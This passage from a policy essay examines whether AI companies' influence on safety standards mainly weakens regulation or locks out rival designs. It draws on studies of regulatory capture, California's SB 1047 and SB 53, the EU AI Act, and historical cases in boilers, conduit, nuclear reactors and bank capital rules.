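The labs' tests of their own models have also had problems. Paskov and colleagues reported in 2024 that rephrasing a benchmark's questions could change the results substantially, and that one benchmark's results were noisy across ten runs of the same test. They wanted standards for sample sizes and statistical testing, which the labs had not yet supplied.

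Drafters can also look outside AI for tried methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve developers' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Some of those methods may not suit AI, but they have a much longer record than anything the labs have devised.

### A common floor

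Competition can push labs to cut corners on safety even if every lab is sincere. Suppose two labs each earn $10 billion if both spend three months testing a model before release. If only one tests, it earns $5 billion and the other, first to market, earns $13 billion. If neither tests, accidents frighten customers and each earns $8 billion. Whatever its rival does, a lab gains $3 billion by skipping the tests, so both skip them and earn $8 billion instead of $10 billion. A fine of more than $3 billion would solve the problem if any lab that skipped the tests were certain to pay it, and both labs should welcome such a fine.

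Anthropic gave this reason for endorsing SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Without the law, Anthropic wrote, labs could face growing incentives to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The endorsement is some evidence against the theory that labs seek rules to burden smaller rivals, because the law exempts smaller companies. But Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it, since it acknowledged that the law would formalise what it and many other leading developers already did. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, and a fine of that size would not deter either lab in the example.

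The labs have since asked for more. Amodei now wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and the power to block a model's release. He had earlier said in an interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions (Rogelberg, 2026). OpenAI's Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. OpenAI (2026) also says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements.

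A common floor requires every company to reach the same level of safety, but each can choose its own method. In the example, any precaution that prevented as many accidents as three months of testing would meet the floor. If the law instead prescribed the leading labs' own tests, those labs would gain the common floor at no extra cost, while a company with a different precaution would have to pay for both that precaution and the tests.

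### Advice or authorship

Drafters can learn what the labs know without having the labs write the rules. Paskov and colleagues propose that vetted independent researchers write and update the EU's standards for testing general-purpose models, with developers committing to help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for giving outside auditors deep, secure access to companies' confidential information. Anthropic is giving what it calls "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic supported it without being a sponsor.

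Some of what lab engineers know is hard to pass on, because an outsider may not know what to ask and an engineer may realise only while drafting that a clause can't work. Mueller and Yoo add that companies apply a standard more willingly if they helped to write it. These are good reasons to let lab engineers comment on every draft, but much weaker reasons to give the labs the deciding vote, especially on clauses that compare their safeguards with somebody else's.

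The labs' own plans for standards differ. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* backs open specifications and third-party checks, so that countries can trust each other's assessments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a body without government oversight, which goes well beyond giving advice.

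### Modular standards based on outcomes

Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, answer the worry that standards entrench incumbents by arguing that differing national rules already burden small companies, and that a well-designed standard would lighten that burden. They want performance standards rather than design standards, and propose a machine-readable "nutrition label" on which developers report matters such as bias, energy use and the sources of their data. The core would change only every few years, while modules for particular fields could change faster.

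This answer depends on being able to measure safety by results, which Mueller and Yoo doubt. They argue that an agency can set a limit on a factory's emissions, but that the risks of AI are too varied to measure so simply. If they are right, AI standards will often have to prescribe methods instead of results.

Even a label can favour one design. Wasi and colleagues noticed that a single energy figure could penalise systems built for unusual hardware, so they require developers to describe the hardware and how they measured its energy use. Their plan for monitoring models after release has a similar problem, which they don't address. Under this plan, a developer could lose its certificate if its model's incident rate departed from the certified figure, and auditors could spot-check the live model. A company that has published its model's weights couldn't supply most of the information this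 monitoring requires.

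## The case that company influence mainly weakens the rules

Some critics agree that AI companies have too much say over regulation, but they expect the result to be exemptions, vague duties, voluntary promises and delay rather than demanding rules that only the largest labs can meet. In their view, the main losers are the public rather than rival developers.

California's SB 1047 is one of the main examples for critics who think company influence weakens the rules. The bill would have imposed documentation and review duties on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry, including OpenAI and Meta, fought it. But in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the federal government's AI safety institute. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats such agreements as a sign that the industry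 had persuaded the government to follow its lead.

Critics also point to differences between what a company says in public and what it asks for in private. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. The forum essay *Reverse Regulatory Capture* notes that in Europe, OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the AI Act's high-risk category, which carries strict requirements.

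### What policy experts feared

For the best-known study of the question, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so the term covers weakened rules as well as rules that shut out newcomers.

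Most interviewees feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They described exemptions for particular companies, a retreat to self-regulation, and duties that fall on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer. One interviewee said companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which stricter rules apply.

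Only three interviewees discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it mattered. One thought AI companies had not yet made enough money to need to protect their markets, which is no longer true. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is reasonable for small newcomers, but it doesn't apply to a company that can afford the training run and wants to publish the weights.

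The interviewees' concern about shifting duties to a model's users has some theoretical support. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system, a specialist firm that adapts it, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. In this model, a weak minimum that binds only the specialist can make the product less safe than having no rule, probably because the developer leaves safety work to the specialist, which then does only what the rule demands. Suitable standards for both firms improve safety and performance in the model.

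When asked how companies exert influence, interviewees in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, which means shaping what policymakers discuss and how. They named advocacy in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and information management, such as withholding details of how a model was trained, in 9.

The figure of 15 covers agenda-setting in general, which includes warnings about losing a race with China and workshops that steer officials towards some harms and away from others, so it is weaker evidence that the labs' practices become defaults than it may look. Wei and colleagues cite two interviews for the specific point about default standards and regulatory approaches, and one for the point about companies choosing the metrics for safety or fairness. A fourth interviewee said that announcements such as Anthropic's safety framework effectively set the agenda for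 regulation.

Another interviewee suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the standards bodies down. Delay would weaken the rules even if their text stayed the same, since late standards have already helped to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements. But this was one person's suspicion, and committees can be slow even when nobody is trying to delay them.

The study is good evidence of what informed people feared in early 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies have achieved. The sample was not random, and the interviewer showed participants a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered. No general-purpose AI rules were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

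### Counting capture in the news

To map the tactics more systematically, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms in five categories and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. The team found 249 instances in 89 of the articles.

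Two of the 27 mechanisms concern standards. One is setting standards in a consortium that excludes other interested parties, and the other is using a dominant market position to dictate practices. Neither is among the ten most common, which together account for about 124 instances. The tenth therefore has at most 12, and so does each standard-setting mechanism.

Companies' disregard for existing laws and their contentious readings of them were much more prominent, at 17 and 14 per cent, and mostly concerned competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. These findings fit the view that companies mainly want fewer constraints.

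However, news reports are a poor place to look for influence over standards. Reuters covers copyright lawsuits but usually not a changed clause in a committee draft. The results also depend heavily on the choice of articles, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the researchers' forum and only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports.

The coding involved a lot of judgement too. Two team members read each article separately and initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They had at least one mechanism in common for another 44 and none for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any labels they couldn't agree on. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, but another pair of readers might well have settled on different labels.

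Birhane and colleagues say they do not seek to measure the extent of capture, though they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their 249 instances are reports of conduct that might lead to capture. A private meeting with a regulator counts even if the regulator ignored everything the company said. Wei and colleagues, however, would want to see a harmful policy that resulted from the meeting.

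Governments may also weaken rules for their own reasons. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety oversight will bring national security through dominance in AI. Companies encourage this belief, and several of Wei and colleagues' interviewees complained about it. But a minister who fears falling behind China might cut the same rules without any lobbying.

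### Safety research as a reason to wait

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge examine how companies can use technical safety methods to hold off binding law. They borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between avoiding a law and changing it. Wu's example of avoidance was file-sharing software, whose designers tried to keep it outside copyright law. For Wu, changing the law mainly meant lobbying, but Yew and Judge add that a technical method can also help to change it.

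Google's 2021 response to the draft AI Act shows how a design can become an argument for a lighter rule. Google wanted the Act to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on users' own devices so that the company never collects the data in one place. It pointed out that a developer using such methods would struggle to show that its datasets met the draft's requirements, or to give authorities direct access to them. These methods may protect privacy, but regulators would have lost a way to inspect the data.

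Yew and Judge's main example from AI safety is evaluation, the testing of models for dangerous abilities. The leading labs' safety frameworks use these tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but the same companies have called the science of testing "nascent" when discussing legislation. OpenAI did so in 2023 when it urged the US government to help the science mature, and Amodei did so in 2024, giving it as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" in California. Yew and Judge see a loop in which the tests are rigorous enough for voluntary commitments but too immature for law, and more research into them strengthens the case for leaving things as they are.

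An innocent explanation is that an immature test may be good enough for a company that can revise its policy next month, but a bad fit for a statute that takes years to amend. Independent researchers have also found the labs' tests noisy and sensitive to wording. And by August 2024 Anthropic judged that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so it wasn't simply using the tests' immaturity to oppose the bill.

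Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety methods fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their evidence is mainly public statements and policy submissions, which show what companies asked for but seldom why a law turned out as it did. For example, Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software, and the final text exempts free and open-source systems apart from certain regulated uses, but many others wanted that exemption too.

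### Who supplies regulators with evidence

If companies can delay law by asking for better evidence, it matters who provides that evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 written comments that American federal agencies had invited on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

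Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but in comments of equal length, universities, government bodies and civil society groups each cited more than twice as many sources. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, while their trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as the businesses did.

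Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often, contrary to what Tran and colleagues had expected and what earlier research on public health had found. Just 38 of the 779 commenters in that analysis made 55 per cent of all the self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations.

This is evidence against one version of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had raised that possibility. The study also makes the industry's calls for evidence-based policy seem rather unconvincing, at least in this setting.

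The citation count is much weaker evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues had no data on how the citations affected the agencies' decisions, and they cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies can also make their case in private meetings and congressional hearings. A citation count can't show what a company chose to leave out, and the information that gives a lab its advantage, such as the results of an internal test, is often unpublished.

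### How a weak standard can still favour one design

The fear that rules will be weak is partly compatible with the fear that they will be written around the incumbents' designs, because how much safety a standard requires doesn't determine how many methods it allows.

A weak standard can still make one company's design the regulatory default. In the earlier example, company A has a closed model with a request filter, and company B has open weights and cleaned training data. Suppose the standard requires a filter but doesn't say how well it must work. A would conform even if its filter stopped only 40 of every 100 dangerous requests, while B would have to justify its method even if its model failed to give useful help with 90 of the same 100.

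A stronger standard could be more neutral. If every model had to withhold useful help on 95 of the 100 requests, and each company could choose its method, both companies would have to improve without having to justify their designs.

A former congressional staffer described this combination to Wei and colleagues. The staffer said that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid further compliance spending while competitors have to rise to their level. Such a rule is weak for the large companies because it changes nothing for them, but a competitor that works differently may find it expensive.

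Vague wording can have the same result more slowly. If a standard calls only for "appropriate" safeguards, an assessor needs something to compare a developer's safeguards with, and the leading labs' published practices are the obvious choice. *Reverse Regulatory Capture* warns that regulators can be captured by passively accepting industry practice. It also warns that broad standards give officials more discretion than precise rules do, which leaves more room for informal influence.

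But many of the outcomes that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared wouldn't favour any particular design. If developers are exempt from a law, or no law exists, they don't have to justify departing from the usual method, although a court might still look to industry practice in a negligence case. A weak, rarely enforced rule is also unlikely to drive a competitor out of the market.

Some lobbying for weaker rules has helped developers outside the largest American labs. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, had the former digital minister Cédric O lobby for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. The open-source exemption that Google sought also benefits Google's open-weight competitors. These cases are evidence of industry influence, but they count against the claim that it leads to foreclosure.

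### "Regulatory capture" as an argument against regulation

Companies also lobby by accusing others of regulatory capture. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta was publishing its models' weights and had good reason to fear a licensing system. Wei and colleagues list LeCun among several corporate figures whose accusations that year seemed to serve their own interests. The list also includes Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts open models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups. The firm also announced that year that it would support political candidates who opposed what it considered misguided regulation.

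In October 2025 the charge came from government as well, when David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a surge in state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. About two weeks earlier California had enacted SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed and which exempts smaller companies.

People who want stricter rules also use the term "regulatory capture", but their complaint is that companies weaken the rules. In November 2023, a few weeks after LeCun's accusation, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, published a report on how large technology companies had undermined the AI Act. A 2026 paper by Birhane and colleagues makes a similar complaint. Because both sides use the term, readers can't tell from it alone whether a writer thinks the rules are too strict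 or too lax.

LeCun could have been right about the labs' motives and still have been defending Meta's business. But an accusation of regulatory capture can do damage before anyone has established whether it is true. Wei and colleagues warn against making it while the rules are still under debate. They cite a 2021 study of Boston's taxi and ride-hailing trade, where talk of regulatory capture helped to legitimise deregulation.

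The two camps often draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may expose the public to capture, because they lack expertise and must get it from dominant companies with interests of their own. Wei and colleagues accept that officials depend on the companies for expertise, but conclude that governments should hire more technical staff and find independent funding for research and auditing. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for contacts between officials and companies, drawing on the experience of tobacco control. These remedies would address both LeCun's complaint and Corporate Europe Observatory's, because an agency with its own experts is better able to reject a needless licensing rule and to notice when an exemption has gone too far.

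## Whether safety standards have shut out rival designs in other industries

Older industries offer better evidence than the AI debate has so far, because some of their disputes went to court, where witnesses testified under oath and judges read internal company documents. Three disputes that reached the US Supreme Court involved companies accused of using a private safety standard against a competitor's product. In nuclear power and banking, rules came to favour established methods without any conspiracy. These five cases can show that exclusion happens and how it works, but not how common it is, since a standard that treats a new design fairly seldom ends up in court.

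### A gas burner without a seal

In the late 1950s Radiant Burners, an Illinois company, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and burner manufacturers, tested burners in its laboratories and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its product twice and never got the seal. It sued the association and ten of its members under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. It claimed that its competitors influenced the tests, that the tests had no objective standards, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than burners the association had approved.

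No law required the seal, but according to the complaint, two of the gas suppliers refused to provide gas for burners that lacked it. Customers had little reason to buy a burner they couldn't get gas for, so manufacturers effectively needed the seal to sell their burners.

The lower courts threw the case out. The appeals court reasoned that the public had not suffered, because total burner sales had not noticeably fallen and the complaint didn't show that buyers had lost a better product. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), holding that the complaint described a kind of boycott that the Sherman Act forbids, whether or not the plaintiff can show wider harm to the public. This matters for any claim of foreclosure because a market can look healthy even after one design has disappeared.

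The justices decided only that the lawsuit could go ahead. Radiant Burners had not yet proved any of its allegations, and the court awarded no damages. In August 1962 the parties were still arguing over which documents the defendants had to hand over. The case is therefore useful for understanding the law, but it provides very little evidence about whether the association had rejected a good burner.

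### An unofficial letter about boilers

The evidence on boilers is much stronger. If the water in a heating boiler drops too low, the boiler can overheat or explode, so the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers calls for a device that automatically cuts off the fuel. The Society published the code as advisory, but 46 states had adopted it.

For decades McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs for boilers with a floating bulb that fell with the water and tripped a switch. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel Corporation began selling a cutoff with a fixed probe. Boiling water surges, so the level can briefly dip below a fixed probe even when the boiler holds plenty of water. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to prevent these dips from causing needless shutdowns.

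In early 1971 a large customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) describes how McDonnell & Miller responded. One of its vice presidents, John James, was also vice chairman of the Society's subcommittee for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking the Society whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to draw a negative answer. The Society's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself. Because he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication", he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.

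The reply, sent on the Society's stationery, warned that a time delay left no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The appeals court pointed out that an installer could mount the probe higher, so that the fuel would stop in time even after the delay. Hardin had read the code as ruling out a time delay, when it required only that the fuel stop in time.

McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 the Society's committee confirmed that the code did not prohibit time delays. Many customers stayed wary anyway. James's part came out only in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months. Before the trial, it sold everything it owned except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

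The court file also contained unusually direct evidence of motive. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because he was skilled at getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. The executive called this a "planned strategy" and credited it for the company's market share of more than 70 per cent. The executive had reason to exaggerate when recommending a colleague, but few critics of AI companies have comparable evidence.

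The parent company of McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000, and the insurance company that employed Hardin settled for $75,000. The trial court ordered the Society to pay $7.5 million, but the appeals court found the amount excessive and sent it back for recalculation. The Supreme Court upheld the Society's liability, with three justices dissenting. It held that a standards body is liable for antitrust violations by officials who act with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders have good reason to think the officials speak for it. The Society was liable even if Hardin had meant only to help McDonnell & Miller, because the Society was best placed to supervise its committees.

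Justice Lewis Powell objected in his dissent that the Society answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year on the boiler code alone, and that it might now stop answering them. The Society instead began publishing its interpretations, which let other engineers find mistakes. The majority had left room for honest judgement, noting that nobody in the case was challenging an interpretation made in good faith and on reasonable safety grounds. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), an ethics article from the American Society of Civil Engineers, similarly accepts that people with a commercial interest may sit on a committee if it balances the interests and everyone discloses theirs.

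### Packing the vote on plastic conduit

Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. In 1980 almost all of it was steel, which the National Electrical Code permitted, while plastic conduit was not allowed. A company called Carlon wanted the 1981 edition to allow its plastic conduit, which it said was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. There was also a real concern that plastic conduit might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

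The National Fire Protection Association, which writes the code, guarded against commercial pressure by barring any single interest from holding more than a third of the seats on its expert panels. According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the responsible panel first rejected Carlon's proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after further fact-finding and demonstrations. But the proposal still needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting, where any attending member who had joined at least 30 days earlier could vote.

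Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting with their own voters. They recruited 230 people. Allied supplied 155 of them, including sales agents, employees from divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies paid more than $100,000 for the recruits' memberships and travel. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The meeting voted 394 to 390 to send the proposal back to the panel. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, the motion would have lost by 390 to 164 without them.

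Carlon had also sought votes from other plastics companies and groups such as fire marshals, but it hadn't enrolled new members to vote. The association's board found that Allied had got around the rules without breaking them, and it let the result stand.

A jury later found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe, but also that it had subverted the association's process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million in lost profits, before trebling. The award covered only the harm Carlon suffered in the market because the code had not approved its conduit, such as customers avoiding it even where it was legal, and included nothing for the effect of states and cities adopting the code as law.

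Allied argued that it was really lobbying governments, since so many of them copy the code, and that antitrust law doesn't punish lobbying. It relied on *Noerr*, a 1961 U.S. Supreme Court decision about a publicity campaign against truckers in which railways argued that heavy trucks damage roads. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't reach such campaigns, even when they are meant to hurt a competitor. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), seven of the nine justices refused to extend that immunity to Allied. They held that a company with an economic interest is not immune if it exercises decision-making power in a private standards body made up of market participants. Such a company may still present evidence to the body, and it may lobby governments directly alongside its competitors.

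By then the association had allowed plastic conduit, first in buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and then in all buildings in the 1987 code. The height limit suggests that concern about high-rise fires had some influence even without the steel companies' votes. The code therefore excluded Carlon's product entirely for one three-year edition and partly for another, and the association lifted the exclusion through its ordinary revision process before the Supreme Court ruled.

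### Reactor rules written around water

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. The US Navy picked this type for its submarines, and American utilities followed. The main American licensing rules, known as Part 50, date from 1956, but regulators added many of the detailed requirements later, when almost every plant they reviewed used light-water reactors.

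The rules on containment are the clearest example of the trouble other designs face. One of the general design criteria calls for an essentially leak-tight barrier around the reactor, which in a light-water plant usually means a massive building of steel and concrete. Some gas-cooled reactors use fuel made of tiny grains of uranium, each wrapped in layers of carbon and ceramic that hold in most of the radioactive material, so their designers argue that the fuel itself provides much of the containment. In 2018 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that such a "functional containment" could be enough. Before then, a developer had to persuade officials that an unfamiliar method would contain radioactive material as the familiar building did. The imagined company B, with its open weights and cleaned training data, would be in much the same position.

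In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write rules for any type of reactor, and these became Part 53. When the NRC (2026) issued Part 53 on 25 March 2026, it acknowledged that the old rules had developed around light-water reactors, and said applicants using Part 53 would no longer need exemptions from requirements meant for those reactors. The rule took effect on 29 April, according to the NRC's summary. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the rule is optional, so a developer can still apply under Part 50 or under Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989.

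The rules are still changing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a further 553-page proposal in July. In October the NRC amended Parts 50 and 53 so that a developer can rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This gives developers another way to show that a new design is safe, though it mainly helps those that have already worked with the government.

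On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued its first construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The permit covers four reactors in Texas, which will mostly make steam for a Dow chemical site. The developer still needs a separate licence to operate them.

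The NRC finished this review on an 18-month schedule, so it began roughly a year before Part 53 took effect, and the permit can't be credited to that rule. The review used an earlier technology-inclusive method, the Licensing Modernization Project. Regulators who want to approve an unusual design can evidently do a good deal under old rules, although the developer depends on their goodwill.

The old rules clearly favoured light-water reactors, but it is uncertain whether they excluded other designs or only made a poor market a little worse. Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, received its construction permit in 1968 and closed in 1989 after years of equipment trouble. From 1978 to 2012 the NRC approved no new power reactors of any type, including light-water ones, largely because utilities had stopped ordering them. However, a developer that expected years of arguing over exemptions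 may never have applied, in which case the NRC's files would contain no refusal.

### Banks' own models and bank capital

Banks must hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from large economies, proposed fixed capital requirements to cover the risk that a bank's traded assets would fall in price. Banks objected that the requirements made too little allowance for holdings that offset each other, and that banks would have to run one system to measure risk for their supervisors and a better one for themselves.

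Many large banks already measured this risk with value at risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value at risk at 99 per cent confidence is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. J.P. Morgan did more than any other bank to make the method standard. Its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, led a 1993 industry study that recommended value at risk for derivatives. In October 1994 the bank published its own version, RiskMetrics, with free market data, so anyone could copy the method without building it from scratch.

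In 1996 the Basel Committee amended its rules to let banks use their own value-at-risk models to set their capital for market risk, if their supervisors approved. A bank had to estimate its losses over ten days at 99 per cent confidence and hold at least three times that amount in capital. A bank with a one-day estimate of $10 million could multiply it by the square root of ten to get a ten-day estimate of about $32 million, and would then need about $95 million of capital. If actual losses exceeded the one-day estimate on ten or more of about 250 trading days, the multiplier rose from three to four.

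J.P. Morgan's influence on this rule was limited. The Committee accepted several kinds of model, but RiskMetrics in its usual form didn't qualify. It gave so much weight to recent days that the average age of its data was about 16 trading days, while the Committee required an average of at least six months. The large banks did win the principle that the rule should use value at risk, calculated with their own models.

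That choice mattered because value at risk ignores how bad the rare losses are. If a bank lends $100 to one borrower who has a 0.9 per cent chance of paying nothing back, the loan's value at risk at 99 per cent confidence is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1 per cent. If the bank instead lends $50 each to two unrelated borrowers with the same chance of default, the chance that at least one defaults is about 1.8 per cent, so value at risk rises to $50, even though spreading the money is safer. Another measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses in the worst 1 per cent of cases. It is $90 for the single loan and about $50 for the pair, so it correctly ranks the pair as safer. Mathematicians had published this criticism of value at risk by the late 1990s.

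The financial crisis exposed the weakness of value at risk. Banks had fitted their models to data from calm years and assumed that they could sell their holdings within days, but the market for mortgage securities froze. The Swiss bank UBS lost more than its one-day estimate on 29 days in 2007, when a sound model would have led it to expect two or three such days. Value at risk let banks enter the crisis with very little capital behind their trading, although heavy borrowing and inflated credit ratings caused much of the damage in 2008.

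In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second capital charge, calculated as if markets were under severe stress. In 2016 it agreed to replace value at risk with expected shortfall for setting capital requirements, and it revised the new standard in 2019. The EU has postponed the switch to expected shortfall more than once.

Banks could still use the fixed charges instead of a model, but the charges usually required more capital. The option to use a model therefore favoured banks that could afford to build one and get it approved. The more serious harm was to the public, because the rule was too weak. The case gives more support to AI critics who expect company influence to produce lax standards than to those who expect it to eliminate competitors.

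### What the five cases have in common

| Case | Intent to exclude | Lever | How long it lasted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas burner | Alleged, unproved when the Supreme Court ruled | Gas suppliers refused unapproved burners | Not established | Supreme Court revived the lawsuit |
| Boiler cutoff | Proved | One official's "unofficial" reading of the code | About 13 months until a correction, with lasting distrust | Damages and settlements; published interpretations |
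| Plastic conduit | Admitted, alongside a genuine safety worry | 230 recruited voters | Three years in low buildings, six in others | Later editions of the code; $3.8 million before trebling |
| Reactors | None shown | Requirements written for light-water plants | Decades | Exemptions, then optional Part 53 |
| Bank models | None shown | Capital rule built on value at risk | From 1996, with a replacement agreed in 2016 | Extra charges, then a new measure |

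Deliberate exclusion was easier to end than unplanned exclusion. The companies injured by Allied's voters and Hardin's letter had somebody to sue and documents to show a jury. A company with an unusual reactor had nobody to sue, because officials had merely written rules for the plants they knew. Changing those rules took an act of Congress and seven more years. Five cases can't establish a general pattern, and a correction can come too late, as it did for Hydrolevel. But critics of AI standards who look only for a cartel may miss the unplanned exclusions that would last longest.

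In the boiler and burner cases, little of the harm came from the wording of the standard. The boiler code never banned time delays, but Hydrolevel lost customers because of how the code was interpreted. Radiant Burners said it lost customers because utilities treated the gas association's voluntary seal as compulsory, although the association had no power over anyone's gas supply. Researchers who checked only the published text would have missed both cases.

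The conduit vote also shows that a safeguard can fail if it covers only part of the process. The one-third limit worked on the expert panel, which approved the rival design, but the meeting that made the final decision had no similar protection.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI shares several of these conditions. A few companies have most of the experience, private experts write standards that can later acquire legal force, and customers or public buyers may treat a voluntary standard as a requirement. Commercial motives also coincide with real dangers. The toxic fumes from burning plastic were a fair reason for caution about Carlon's conduit, just as a developer's inability to recall open weights is a fair reason for caution about some models. But these dangers don't settle whether a competitor should have the deciding vote.

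Banking is the closest technical parallel to AI. A test of a model's dangerous abilities, like an estimate of value at risk, can look precise while missing the rare event that matters most, and in both industries the supervised companies know the method better than their supervisors do. Banks could check their models against daily losses, but AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes, so a bad test could stay in use longer.

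But AI changes far faster than boilers or conduit. The National Electrical Code comes out every three years, and Carlon could still sell in 1984 the tubing it had wanted to sell in 1981. An AI developer that waited three years for a revised standard would have an obsolete model, so a short exclusion could do more damage in AI. Fast change also makes it harder for incumbents to keep their own designs as the standard, because a standard written around today's leading systems may soon fit none of the systems on sale. Reactor rules lasted partly because utilities run the same plants for decades. In AI, ways of documenting and auditing a system may well outlast any particular architecture.

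Exclusion is also harder to enforce against software. A gas burner is useless without a gas supplier, and a building inspector has to approve conduit, but people can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A standard would probably hurt such a model most by deterring customers who need outside approval, such as hospitals, banks and government departments, or by leading cloud companies to refuse to host it.

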